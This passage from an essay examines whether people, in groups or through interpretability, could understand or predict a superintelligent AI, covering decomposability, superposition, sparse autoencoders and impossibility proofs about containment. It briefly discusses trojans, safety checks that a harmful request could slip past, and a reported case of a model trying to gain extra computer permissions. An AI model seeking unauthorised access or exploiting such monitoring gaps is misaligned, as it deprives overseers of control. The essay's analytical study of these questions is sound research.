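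Losing information between levels is a bigger obstacle than finding enough people. Suppose a system has a million parts, each with a report on it, and each worker can combine ten reports into one. Then 100,000 workers at the lowest level would report to 10,000 above them, and so on up to a single person at the sixth level. That makes 111,111 people, fewer than many companies employ. But if every level lost 5 per cent of what mattered, only about 74 per cent would remain in the final report.

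Summaries would be especially likely to lose details that matter only in combination with others. In a detective novel, a remark about a stopped clock in the second chapter may explain the murder in the twentieth, but someone summarising only the second chapter would have no reason to mention the clock. Similarly, a researcher who studied one component of an AI system might leave out a detail that looked trivial until someone compared it with a detail from another component. A system that was trying to hide something would have good reason to spread it across components in this way. Passing reports upwards is therefore not enough. Someone who finds a potentially important detail must also be able to go back and ask the other researchers whether they noticed anything related to it.

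In 2009, by contrast, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wanted to know whether groups could solve problems that "do not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", according to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Polymath as an Epistemic Community* (2024). He invited people to work on one together in the comments on a blog, and six weeks later the project counted as a success. The paper mentions two results of this Polymath Project, a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics and a better limit on the gaps between prime numbers.

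The project is good evidence that a group can discover something its members had not discovered separately, but weaker evidence that a group can understand more than any member could. Every participant could read the whole discussion, and the published proof of the first theorem is only 45 pages long, so one expert can study it alone. If a group were studying something as large as a superintelligence, nobody could follow the whole discussion.

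The classification project needed both arrangements. The mathematicians divided the proof into hundreds of papers, but they also relied heavily on talking. They spent a year together in Chicago in 1960–61, exchanged graduate students and circulated results long before publication. As a result, outsiders found it hard to contribute, and much of the knowledge that connected the parts of the proof was never published.

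### What a group needs in order to understand

A group can understand a system only if, for every part that matters, it has a living member who understands that part and can be reached. The quasithin groups show that a field can believe for years that it has covered everything when it hasn't. One expert per part is too few. Suppose a system has 300 parts with one expert each, and each expert has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in a year. If they leave independently of one another, the chance that every part still has its expert after a year is about 0.2 per cent. With two experts per part, the chance that every part still has at least one is about 89 per cent.

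The group also has to know how the parts connect. A brake specialist and an alignment specialist can each understand their own system fully and still miss a noise caused by the two interacting. Knowledge of these connections can also become too large for one person. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs that could interact, and even more groups of three. Gorenstein's 16 steps were manageable because most parts of the proof depended on the others only through the theorems they established. Whether people can draw up a comparable plan of a neural network depends on how strongly its parts interact.

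Finally, people must be able to ask the group a question and get an answer that draws on all the relevant members. If two people each know a different half of a joke, neither gets it until one of them speaks. Celine and Tamika can both answer questions about Rome, but nobody can get a single answer from them as a pair. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe a more demanding version of this condition for proofs. If somebody found a counterexample to the theorem, the community should be able to trace it to the step that had failed, even if no single mathematician could. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to trace unexpected behavior to the part of the group's account that was wrong. The answer also has to come in time. A ship's crew may have only minutes, while the mathematicians needed more than twenty years to close the largest gap in their proof.

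A group that met these conditions would have the abilities Delarivière requires, whether or not we also say that it has a mind. The point about composition does not rule out such a group, but it does mean that the group would have to do much more than train a specialist for every part. If some part depended on an alien concept, the group could not cover that part, however well it was organised.

Even if a group came to understand a superintelligence, most people would have to rely on its word, as people who have never read the classification proof rely on mathematicians. The official who has to decide whether to switch the system off will probably not be one of the specialists, so she will need some reason to believe the short answer they give her.

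## Whether a neural network can be understood part by part

Researchers can divide up the work of understanding a neural network only if what they learn about a part still holds when the part is back in place. Woodside and Hendrycks doubt that this is true of deep networks. In their post, they warn against separating a complex system into parts, analysing each part and combining the results, and they list five assumptions that people often wrongly make when they "divide and conquer" in this way.

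They credit the list to Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. Leveson explains in *Safety III* (2020) that scientists and engineers dealt with complexity this way for several hundred years, and that it works perfectly for some purposes. The weight of a complicated machine, for example, is the sum of the weights of its pieces. Engineers also calculate a machine's reliability from that of its components. Leveson objects to treating safety the same way, because safety depends on how the components interact.

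### Five assumptions

Divide and conquer assumes that:

1. taking the system apart does not distort its properties;
2. each part works independently;
3. a part behaves the same alone as in the whole;
4. the parts have no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions;
5. one can study the interactions two parts at a time.

Neural networks violate all five to some degree. Researchers usually study a component separately by silencing it and observing what changes. The later layers then receive a combination of activations that may never occur in normal use. The output may change because of this unusual input rather than the loss of the component's contribution, so separating the component can itself distort the result.

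The neurons in one layer don't affect one another's calculations, but they aren't independent, because they share inputs. Leveson's account of the Bhopal disaster, in which a chemical plant in India released a toxic gas, shows why that matters. The plant had a scrubber, a flare tower, a refrigeration unit and alarms, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would have made a disaster seem practically impossible. If five safeguards each independently fail one time in a hundred, all five fail together one time in ten billion. But the company was cutting costs, so the scrubber and flare tower were out of operation for lack of maintenance, and managers had turned off the refrigeration unit. Several components of an AI system might likewise look like separate checks on harmful requests but all rely on the same earlier feature. A harmful request that this feature misclassified would get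 past all of them.

The role a part seems to play can also depend on which inputs researchers test it with. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model. The researchers looked for the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of sentences, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. The first description had covered only some of what the neuron did.

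A single pass through a transformer has no feedback loops, since each layer passes its results only to later ones. A loop appears when the model writes, because every word it produces becomes part of its next input. A system that acts in the world also has a loop through the things it changes. In Leveson's example, an autopilot wrongly registers a stall and starts a descent. The surprised pilots try to climb, and the two reactions together may endanger the aircraft in a way nobody would discover by studying the autopilot alone.

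Nonlinear interactions are essential to a neural network. If it only multiplied and added, all its layers would reduce to a single table of weights, and having many layers would achieve nothing. The rule that replaces negative numbers with zero prevents this, but it also makes studying the parts in pairs unreliable. Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, then subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 0 when only one or two of the inputs are 1, and outputs 1 when all three are. A researcher who had tested every input and every pair would wrongly conclude that the neuron always outputs 0.

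An aircraft violates some of these assumptions too, but Leveson argues that people can understand cars and aircraft, since otherwise they could not build and operate them. However, engineers designed those machines, so somebody knows the principles on which they work. Developers build and operate language models without knowing the corresponding principles.

### Strong blocks and weak links

The assumptions can also be false but close enough to the truth to be useful. This happens in what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where parts interact strongly within blocks and weakly between them.

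Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between neighbours on opposite sides of a room's wall, and not directly between cubicles that share no wall. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room will be at almost the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

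In the short run, then, one can study each room almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run the rooms affect one another, but only through their overall temperatures. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

Counting the possible interactions shows how much effort this can save. A system with 10,000 parts has

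10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs of parts. Now suppose that the parts form 100 blocks of 100, and that the blocks affect one another only as blocks. Each block has 4,950 pairs inside it, and there are another 4,950 pairs of blocks, so the total is

100 × 4,950 + 4,950 = 499,950,

which is a hundred times fewer. The saving is greater for interactions between three things at once. The single parts form about 1.7 × 10^11 triples, while the blocks reduce this to about 16 million.

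But the links between blocks can matter even if each one is weak. In this system, each part has 99 neighbours in its own block and 9,900 parts outside it. If each outside link is a hundredth as strong as an inside one, and all the links act in the same direction, the outside links together are as strong as the inside ones. Researchers can ignore the outside links only if most of them are absent or cancel out. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe AI models as systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections, and such a system may not divide into useful blocks.

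Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of all imaginable systems. He uses a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why nature nevertheless contains so many of them. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch out of ten larger units, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If each part added carries a 1 per cent risk of interruption, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. This estimate leaves out most of the time Hora spends on units he completes, and including it reduces the figure to about 2,000.

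Simon argues that the same is true of evolution, because complex forms appear much faster when they can build on stable intermediate ones. His argument gives us less reason to expect separable parts in a neural network, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and doesn't lose its progress between adjustments. The loss also usually depends only on the network's answers, so a network can score just as well without separable parts.

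Blocks may form anyway. In the network that adds modulo 113, most neurons fall into groups by frequency. Nobody could have found these groups by looking at which neurons were next to each other. Simon makes the same point about nerve cells and telephone wires. They allow strong interactions at great distances, so one has to identify the blocks by finding out what interacts with what.

He also notes that consumers in an economy have strong links to most industries, so the economy does not divide neatly even though the industries mostly do. A transformer is similar in that each component adds its output to a running list of numbers that every later component can read. Two components may therefore interact without any special connection between them, and researchers have to work out which earlier outputs a later component uses.

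Simon suggests that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. He leaves it partly open whether we understand the world because it is organised in levels, or whether it looks that way because we cannot see the parts that are not. The same doubt applies to interpretability. Researchers who find a tidy circuit know that the network contains one, but they may have found it because their methods can detect only tidy circuits.

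### From transistors to programs

Someone who knows every part of a system and how the parts connect may still not understand the whole. A computer scientist may know how a transistor works, how to combine transistors into a processor, how to write programs for that processor, and how to build and train a neural network with those programs. But she still doesn't know what the trained network is doing.

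Some AI safety researchers conclude that interpretability does not compose, meaning that people may be unable to interpret a system even if they understand each part and how the parts are connected. They object in particular to the proposal to hire ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. As the number of circuits grows, combining the results becomes a larger share of the work, and the proposal does not explain how to do it. Similarly, someone could confirm that every logic gate in a computer was working correctly without noticing that the program was emptying a bank account.

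Computers are also the best reply to this argument, because people understand very large programs by working at several levels. A logic gate treats any voltage near the bottom of its range as 0 and any voltage near the top as 1, and outputs a clean 0 or 1. Small errors therefore disappear at every step, and a programmer can rely on the 0s and 1s without thinking about voltages. Other programmers can use her code without reading it, as long as they know what it is supposed to do. The core of the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and its developers can still find and fix faults in it.

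The reply shows that composition can work, but it works in computers because engineers designed each level to be understood without most of the detail below it. Training does not provide such levels. A small activation in a neural network may be noise or a weak sign of something important, and no general rule separates the two. Interpretability researchers therefore have to discover a higher level of description that nobody planned, as Nanda and colleagues did when they recognised rotations in the weights of the adding network.

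Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the most useful abilities of language models cannot be fully explained in rules that people could read. A full set of such rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied "if–then" rules collected from human experts. Expert systems were much weaker than language models, so readable rules cannot account for everything the models do.

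The history shows only that the rules people wrote down in the 1980s were too weak. Programmers collected those rules by interviewing experts, who could not put much of their skill into words. Researchers who study a network do not rely on experts' descriptions and might extract rules that no expert would have thought of. Cheng's argument also proves too much, since it would apply to any system that outperformed the expert systems of its day, including a chess program that people had written line by line.

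### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are the obvious parts of a neural network to study, and some early results suggested that a network could be understood through them. In 2015, researchers began producing pictures of what most strongly activated a given neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to respond to specific things, such as whiskers. But Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that pictures nobody has hand-picked are often too strange to match with any human concept.

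The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature, when it is present, adds a pair of numbers to the two activations:

A adds (1, 0)

B adds (−0.5, 0.87)

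C adds (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length that point 120 degrees apart. To find out whether A is present, a later neuron multiplies each of the two activations by A's corresponding number and adds the products. If only A is present, the result is 1. If only B or only C is present, the result is −0.5, which the usual rule replaces with zero. The network can tell the three features apart using only two neurons.

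The arrangement works well only if few features are present at once. When A and B occur together, each registers at half its proper strength. When all three occur together, their contributions cancel and both activations are zero. But most features are absent most of the time. Few sentences, for example, mention both volcanoes and tax law. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the arrows can also be much closer to right angles, so they interfere less and the layer can represent many more features than it has neurons.

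Someone who studied only the first of the two neurons would find that it rises with A and falls with B and C. If these features were unrelated, the neuron would seem to have a bizarre meaning. The layer as a whole would still be simple, but the researcher would have divided it in the wrong way. Superposition is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to assign one neuron to each researcher, but features might still be suitable parts.

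Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to recover the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns the list of activations x into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from it:

f = max(0, Ex + b)

x′ = Df + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and max(0, …) again replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces

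|x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term measures how badly x′ matches the original activations. The second is a penalty that makes most entries of f zero, and a larger λ makes the penalty stricter. If the method works, each entry of f stands for one feature. In the example with two neurons, a good autoencoder would produce three entries, one each for A, B and C.

The formula scores an autoencoder on how briefly and accurately it describes the original network's activations, so an autoencoder can score well even if the network does not use the same units. Researchers also have to choose λ and the length of f, and different choices can produce different features. When several teams applied sparse autoencoders to the same model, their lists of features did not match. This is a serious problem for the view that features are the natural parts of the network.

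In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority because of disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline on one practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users wrote. They suggest that some concepts may be spread too widely across the network for the method to find, or that the network may not use a neat set of human concepts at all.

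The comparison is a fair test of whether autoencoders are useful for detecting harmful intent, but a less direct test of whether networks have understandable parts. A detector built for one purpose can use any pattern that helps, including several features at once, whereas an autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations without being designed for a particular question. The poor result could also come from the formula, which may discard a weak but important feature because it contributes little to rebuilding the activations.

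### Parts that replace one another

Even with suitable units, researchers have to find out which of them carry out a given task. In 2023, after months of intensive work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, DeepMind researchers identified a group of components that seemed responsible for one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, these components did it less well, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. The study is old, and the labour it took is a poor guide to what better tools could do. The sensitivity to format is a more lasting problem, because an explanation that holds for only one way of asking a question may fail when it matters.

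A model may also have several parts that can do the same work. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that models often keep much of their overall behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that we learn far less from individual components than from the way they are organised. But an aircraft is not hard to understand just because it can fly on one of its two engines. The spare engine does make it unreliable to test whether each engine matters by removing it. Someone who removed one engine at a time and saw the aircraft keep flying might conclude that it needs neither.

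She would discover her mistake by removing both, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical in a large network. Suppose a network has 10,000 components and researchers can run a thousand experiments a second. Removing every pair of components would take about 14 hours, and removing every triple would take more than five years. The number of possible sets of components has more than 3,000 digits.

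Researchers do not have to try every set of components, because they can read the weights and use what they already know to guess which belong together. Still, no known shortcut works quickly for every network. Suppose most of a network checks whether its input meets a long list of logical conditions, and one last component passes on the answer. Removing this component changes the network's output only if some input meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in all cases.

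Most components of real networks are probably much easier to assess, since they affect the output on ordinary inputs. Trojans might be an exception. Woodside and Hendrycks use this term for hidden behaviour that appears only in special secret situations, such as when a model receives a particular instruction. The components responsible might do nothing in any experiment that did not include the instruction. Researchers could still notice them by asking why some components never seem to do anything, but superposition makes that harder, because the same neurons may also represent other features.

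### What a complete set of labels would provide

Woodside and Hendrycks claim that a model might not be interpretable even if researchers had labelled every neuron. They imagine a label for a neuron that detects whiskers at certain angles, sometimes the "A" key on a keyboard, and a kind of noise that is hard to describe. Superposition explains why real labels might look like this. But suppose a better method replaced them with labels for features, each naming a single concept.

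One person could read a million 30-word labels in about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The model would also meet Lipton's condition for decomposability if each label made sense by itself. But Woodside and Hendrycks are right that the reader would still not understand the model, because the labels would describe what activates each feature and not what the model does as a result.

Anthropic came across this difficulty in 2026 when it studied cases where its model Claude Mythos had tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was using. With a sparse autoencoder, Anthropic found active features for security risks, unsafe patterns in code and persistence after failure. Blocking the features for security risks and unsafe code made the model behave more aggressively, apparently because it had been using them to detect dangerous actions and avoid them. The labels seem to have been correct,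 but anyone who relied on them alone would have expected blocking these features to make the model less aggressive.

Conversely, people can understand a system whose parts have no names. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can describe every image in a collection as the average image plus different amounts of a few basic patterns. When the images are faces or handwritten digits, it is hard to say in English what the patterns show, but anyone who can add can follow how they combine and predict exactly what will happen if one is removed. Woodside and Hendrycks use this example to ask how we could expect to interpret more complicated systems if we cannot interpret this one, but all we lack here is names for the patterns.

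Labels are still useful as an index. An investigator looking for where a model registers that it is being tested could use them to choose which features to study first, instead of starting with a million unknown ones. She would then have to trace what those features affect and check her account by changing them. Hendrycks and Hiscott illustrate the need for such checks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision. These maps often look convincing, but a 2020 study found that they hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they cannot have been showing much of what the network had learned.

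### Networks trained to come apart

Developers might avoid some of these problems by training networks whose parts interact less. One way is to require most of the weights to be zero. Two fully connected layers of 512 neurons have 262,144 connections between them. If each neuron in the second layer may keep only eight inputs, there are 4,096. A researcher can then follow a result back through the network without considering hundreds of small influences at each step, and the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

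Forbidding connections would probably make the network less capable. It might have used any of them, so without them it may need more neurons to do the same task, or do it less well. Woodside and Hendrycks quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict in prediction. A company that accepted a weaker model in order to understand it would be competing with companies that had not.

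However, restricting the parts of a system can improve the whole. Leveson gives the example of air traffic control. If each airline chose its own best schedule, more aircraft might arrive at a popular airport than its runways and gates could handle. Controllers deny some airlines the schedule they want, and more flights get through as a result. The adding network is a small example of the same effect, since it gave better answers after Nanda and colleagues removed everything except its five frequencies. It is uncertain whether this also happens with harder tasks.

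Removing connections also doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand what remains. A computer chip is an extremely sparse network, because an ordinary transistor uses only three terminals. An engineer given a chip with billions of transistors and no design documents could trace any wire and still not know what the chip was for. Fewer connections would make her measurements easier, but she would still have to work out which groups of transistors formed a unit and what each unit did.

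## Whether a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, understood all its code. But as Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI*, they did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. People can therefore understand every part of a machine and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

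Woodside and Hendrycks generalize this in the last premise of their argument, which is that anyone who can reliably predict a more intelligent agent is about as intelligent as that agent. If this rule had no exceptions, no interpretability method could let ordinary people predict a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be nearly superintelligent.

### From science fiction to a proof

The idea comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes how writers who tried to tell realistic stories about future technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Even careful extrapolation soon led them to machines more intelligent than people, and they could not tell what would happen after that. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea with him on an email list, Vinge made the more modest claim that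 superhuman intelligence would lead to kinds of progress that were qualitatively less understandable than earlier ones. He expected a change about as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, to a human. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he joked that he had no business doing so.

Yudkowsky accepts that a smarter agent's actions are hard to predict, but not that the outcomes are. The reference site Arbital, for which he wrote, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" to mean that when an agent is intelligent enough, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about how things will end. The entry, which Yampolskiy quotes, rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

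The difficulty also depends on where the agent is acting. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. She cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but she knows that it will not knock the board over. A stronger kind of uncontainability, also described on Arbital, would be more worrying, because the agent would succeed by a plan that people could not have thought of and would not have recognised as a winning one even if shown it in advance.

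Yampolskiy goes furthest, offering a proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

### What the proof establishes

In chess, anyone who could predict Kasparov's move in every position, without help and within the time limit, could play as well as he does. More generally, a person who could predict all of an agent's decisions under similar constraints could match its performance by imitating it, at least where performance depends only on making the right decisions.

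However, the proof rules out only that she can predict every decision. It shows that she would get at least one wrong, but not which one or how many. Rao's theorem about short explanations has the same weakness. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He describes his result as a general limit on how good they can be, but the proof does not establish where that limit lies.

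Woodside and Hendrycks need more than this, because they write of "reliably" predicting a smarter person, and reliable predictions need not be perfect. A spectator who correctly predicts 95 per cent of a champion's moves will be wrong about two moves, on average, in a game where the champion makes 40. If she played the moves she predicted, she would depart from the champion's play about twice a game, and against a strong opponent one bad move can be enough to lose. She would be a very reliable predictor and still a much weaker player. But the few moves she failed to foresee might be the ones that decided the game, just as the few decisions of a superintelligence that people failed to foresee might be the dangerous ones.

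A forecaster can even give accurate probabilities without any skill worth imitating. Suppose she often cannot tell which of five moves the champion will play, so she gives each a 20 per cent chance. If he plays the moves she rates at 20 per cent a fifth of the time, her probabilities are accurate. But a program that picked one of the five at random would play much worse than the champion, who knows which one is good in the position.

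The proof also doesn't cover understanding a decision after the fact, as experts did with AlphaGo's 37th move. This is often easier than predicting the decision, because knowing what was decided shows where to look for reasons.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess ratings show how different it is to predict actions and to predict outcomes. Under the Elo system, the usual way of rating chess players, a player who is rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

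E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 400 points, this gives

E = 1 / (1 + 1/10) = 10/11,

or about 0.91. A spectator who knows only the two ratings can therefore make a good forecast of the result, even if she has never played chess. Over a match the forecast is better still. If we ignore draws and treat the games as independent, the stronger player will win a ten-game match with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

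The same spectator has practically no chance of predicting the moves. Even if she could guess each one correctly half the time, which would take considerable skill, her chance of getting 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion. If the gap between the players grows to 800 points, the better player's expected score rises to 0.99, so the result becomes easier for her to predict even though that player's moves probably become harder to guess.

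Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how a weaker mind can predict the outcome of a stronger mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves. He imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better still has a definite meaning, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win. In another example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, and he can't predict any of the turns but expects to arrive at the airport.

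A commenter on the post found this unremarkable, because every thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature months ahead but cannot predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The outcome is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it.

Such a forecast requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and that it is capable enough to succeed in the circumstances. The rules of chess define Kasparov's goal, and his record is evidence of his ability. A superintelligence would presumably be capable enough, but people might not know its goal, and without that knowledge the forecast can go badly wrong. If the driver secretly wanted his passenger to miss her flight, his first few turns might look the same, and greater competence would make him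 more likely to succeed.

Knowing the goal is not enough to foresee the side effects either. The passenger may correctly predict that she will reach the airport without knowing that her friend will run a red light to get her there. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. People who asked a superintelligence to cure a disease might correctly predict that it would find a cure, but not what it would do to find one.

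Some forecasts do not depend on knowing the final goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a huge alien machine. They could infer from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that it moved materials and energy efficiently, even if they had no idea what for. Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who predicts in a comment on Vinge that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom adds that if several superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. These predictions are plausible, but people who want to know whether a particular system is lying to them need much more specific ones.

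### Insects and people

Conitzer's ants could not form the concept of an anteater farm, but in the debate with Vinge, Hal Finney used insects to argue for a more hopeful conclusion. He suggested asking whether an insect's simple model of the world works for humans at the level of detail the insect needs. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long lived off humans without predicting anything about human society. Finney concluded that people might similarly foresee some simple aspects of a superior being's behaviour while understanding hardly any of its thinking.

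The example shows that a much weaker mind, or something that may not be a mind at all, can have useful expectations about a stronger one. But insects acquired these expectations through evolution, in which many individuals with worse instincts died. Their instincts also fail when people do something new, such as spraying an insecticide. People could likewise learn from long experience how superintelligences usually behave, but only if they survived the early mistakes.

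### Why no program can detect all harmful programs

The proof that imitation would follow from prediction is informal. Computer science has stricter proofs that some things cannot be predicted, and some researchers apply them to superintelligence. The oldest concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a checker could always answer correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the answer is "runs for ever" and runs for ever if the answer is "stops". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

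Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend this to harm. They construct a program that takes another program T and an input I, and does two things in order:

1. run T on I;
2. carry out an action that harms people.

The program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it harms people if T stops on I and is harmless if T runs for ever. A checker that could determine whether any given program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program a computer can run and that its input might be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can compute whether such a machine will do harm, and so that containing it is impossible in principle.

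They also cite Rice's theorem, which generalises the point. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others do not, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

These theorems are correct, but they have little to do with intelligence. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, so the same proof applies to its software. If the theorems showed that nobody could predict a superintelligence, they would show the same about a spreadsheet that lets its users write small programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves remark that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety.

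The theorems also concern a single method that must work for every program. They do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is harmless, or from noticing that another is harmful. If T stops at once, for example, anyone can see that the two-step program above will do harm.

A checker also doesn't have to give a definite answer each time. It could approve the programs it can prove safe and block all the others, including some that are harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the control strategy also allows every harmless action. They also object on practical grounds that methods for proving programs correct work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that people could use against epidemics or poverty would have to deal with the whole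 world. This objection may well be right, but it is a judgement about what engineers will be able to prove, and the theorem does not support it.

The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. Without new input, a machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Someone could find out which by watching it for long enough, but this is hopeless for all but the smallest machines, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states. For real computers, the problem is therefore another limit of size rather than a logical impossibility, and people can often get around such limits by finding structure in the particular system.

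Even very small machines can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues describe an imaginary computer with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36534 steps. They present this as evidence that a superintelligence would be even harder to predict, but it also shows that a system with no intelligence can be extremely hard to predict.

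### A sequence that contradicts its predictor

Legg (2006) studies prediction more directly in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He defines a predictor as a program that reads the first digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next. The predictor has learned to predict the sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. It has unlimited computing time, memory and data, so any remaining limits do not come from a lack of resources.

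No predictor can learn every sequence that a program can produce. For any p, Legg builds a sequence that contradicts each of its guesses:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing)

x₂ = 1 − p(x₁)

x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂)

and so on. Whenever p guesses 0, the next digit is 1, and whenever p guesses 1, it is 0.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has occurred more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. The count starts tied, so it guesses 0, and the first digit is 1. Now 1 is ahead, so it guesses 1, and the second digit is 0. The count is tied again, and the pattern repeats. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence just alternates between 1 and 0. A better predictor might notice the alternation, but a different sequence would contradict that predictor every time. Guessing in probabilities doesn't help much, because the next digit can always be the one the predictor considers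 less likely.

The program that produces the contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to do the opposite, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg uses this to prove that powerful predictors must be complex. If a predictor can learn every sequence whose shortest program has at most n bits, then the shortest program for its own contrary sequence must have more than n bits, because the predictor cannot learn that sequence. But that program is at most slightly longer than the predictor, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long.

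Legg's theorem resembles Woodside and Hendrycks's premise, with complexity in place of intelligence, but it applies to a predictor that must learn to predict all sequences up to a certain complexity. A single very complex sequence may be easy to predict. For example, if a million random digits are followed by nothing but zeros, the shortest program that generates the sequence is long, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. Legg also proves that for every n there are individual sequences of roughly that complexity that no much simpler predictor can learn. Mathematically, a superintelligence's behaviour could be of either kind. People studying one would also be working on a single system, so they would not need a method that worked for every possible system.

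Complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that produces something, is not a measure of intelligence. A long list of random digits is very complex in this sense but has no abilities.

The contrary sequence also shows that a simple agent can defeat a much cleverer predictor. Suppose that a superintelligence announces whether a child will raise her left hand or her right, and the child then raises the other one. She can do this every time without understanding how the superintelligence made its forecast. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that an agent surprises the person predicting it in proportion to how much more intelligent it is than that person. The rule fails here because the child is less intelligent than the superintelligence, which still cannot predict her.

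The child succeeds only because she hears the forecast first. If the forecast were written down and hidden from her, she would have to outwit the superintelligence in some other way. People who made forecasts about an AI system would have a similar reason to keep them secret, because a system that learned what its operators expected could then do something else.

### Systems with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without waiting for it to get there. According to the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, many other systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run or do an equally long calculation. He calls this computational irreducibility.

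Some AI safety researchers have used irreducibility to argue against detailed mechanistic interpretability. They compare a large neural network acting in the world to an ecosystem, in which many parts interact in complex ways and every change creates new conditions. If such a system is irreducible, knowing its internal details doesn't let anyone predict its behavior faster than running it in its exact environment would. These researchers expect more from rough models, such as those from game theory, which make fewer predictions but may hold in new situations.

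The argument depends on trained networks being irreducible, which nobody has shown. The adding network is a small counterexample, because someone who knows the procedure it learned can skip nearly all of its quarter of a million multiplications and still get the same answers. Larger networks may contain many such regularities along with parts that allow no shortcut. Even if there were no quicker way to calculate everything a network does, there might be a quick way to answer a particular question about it.

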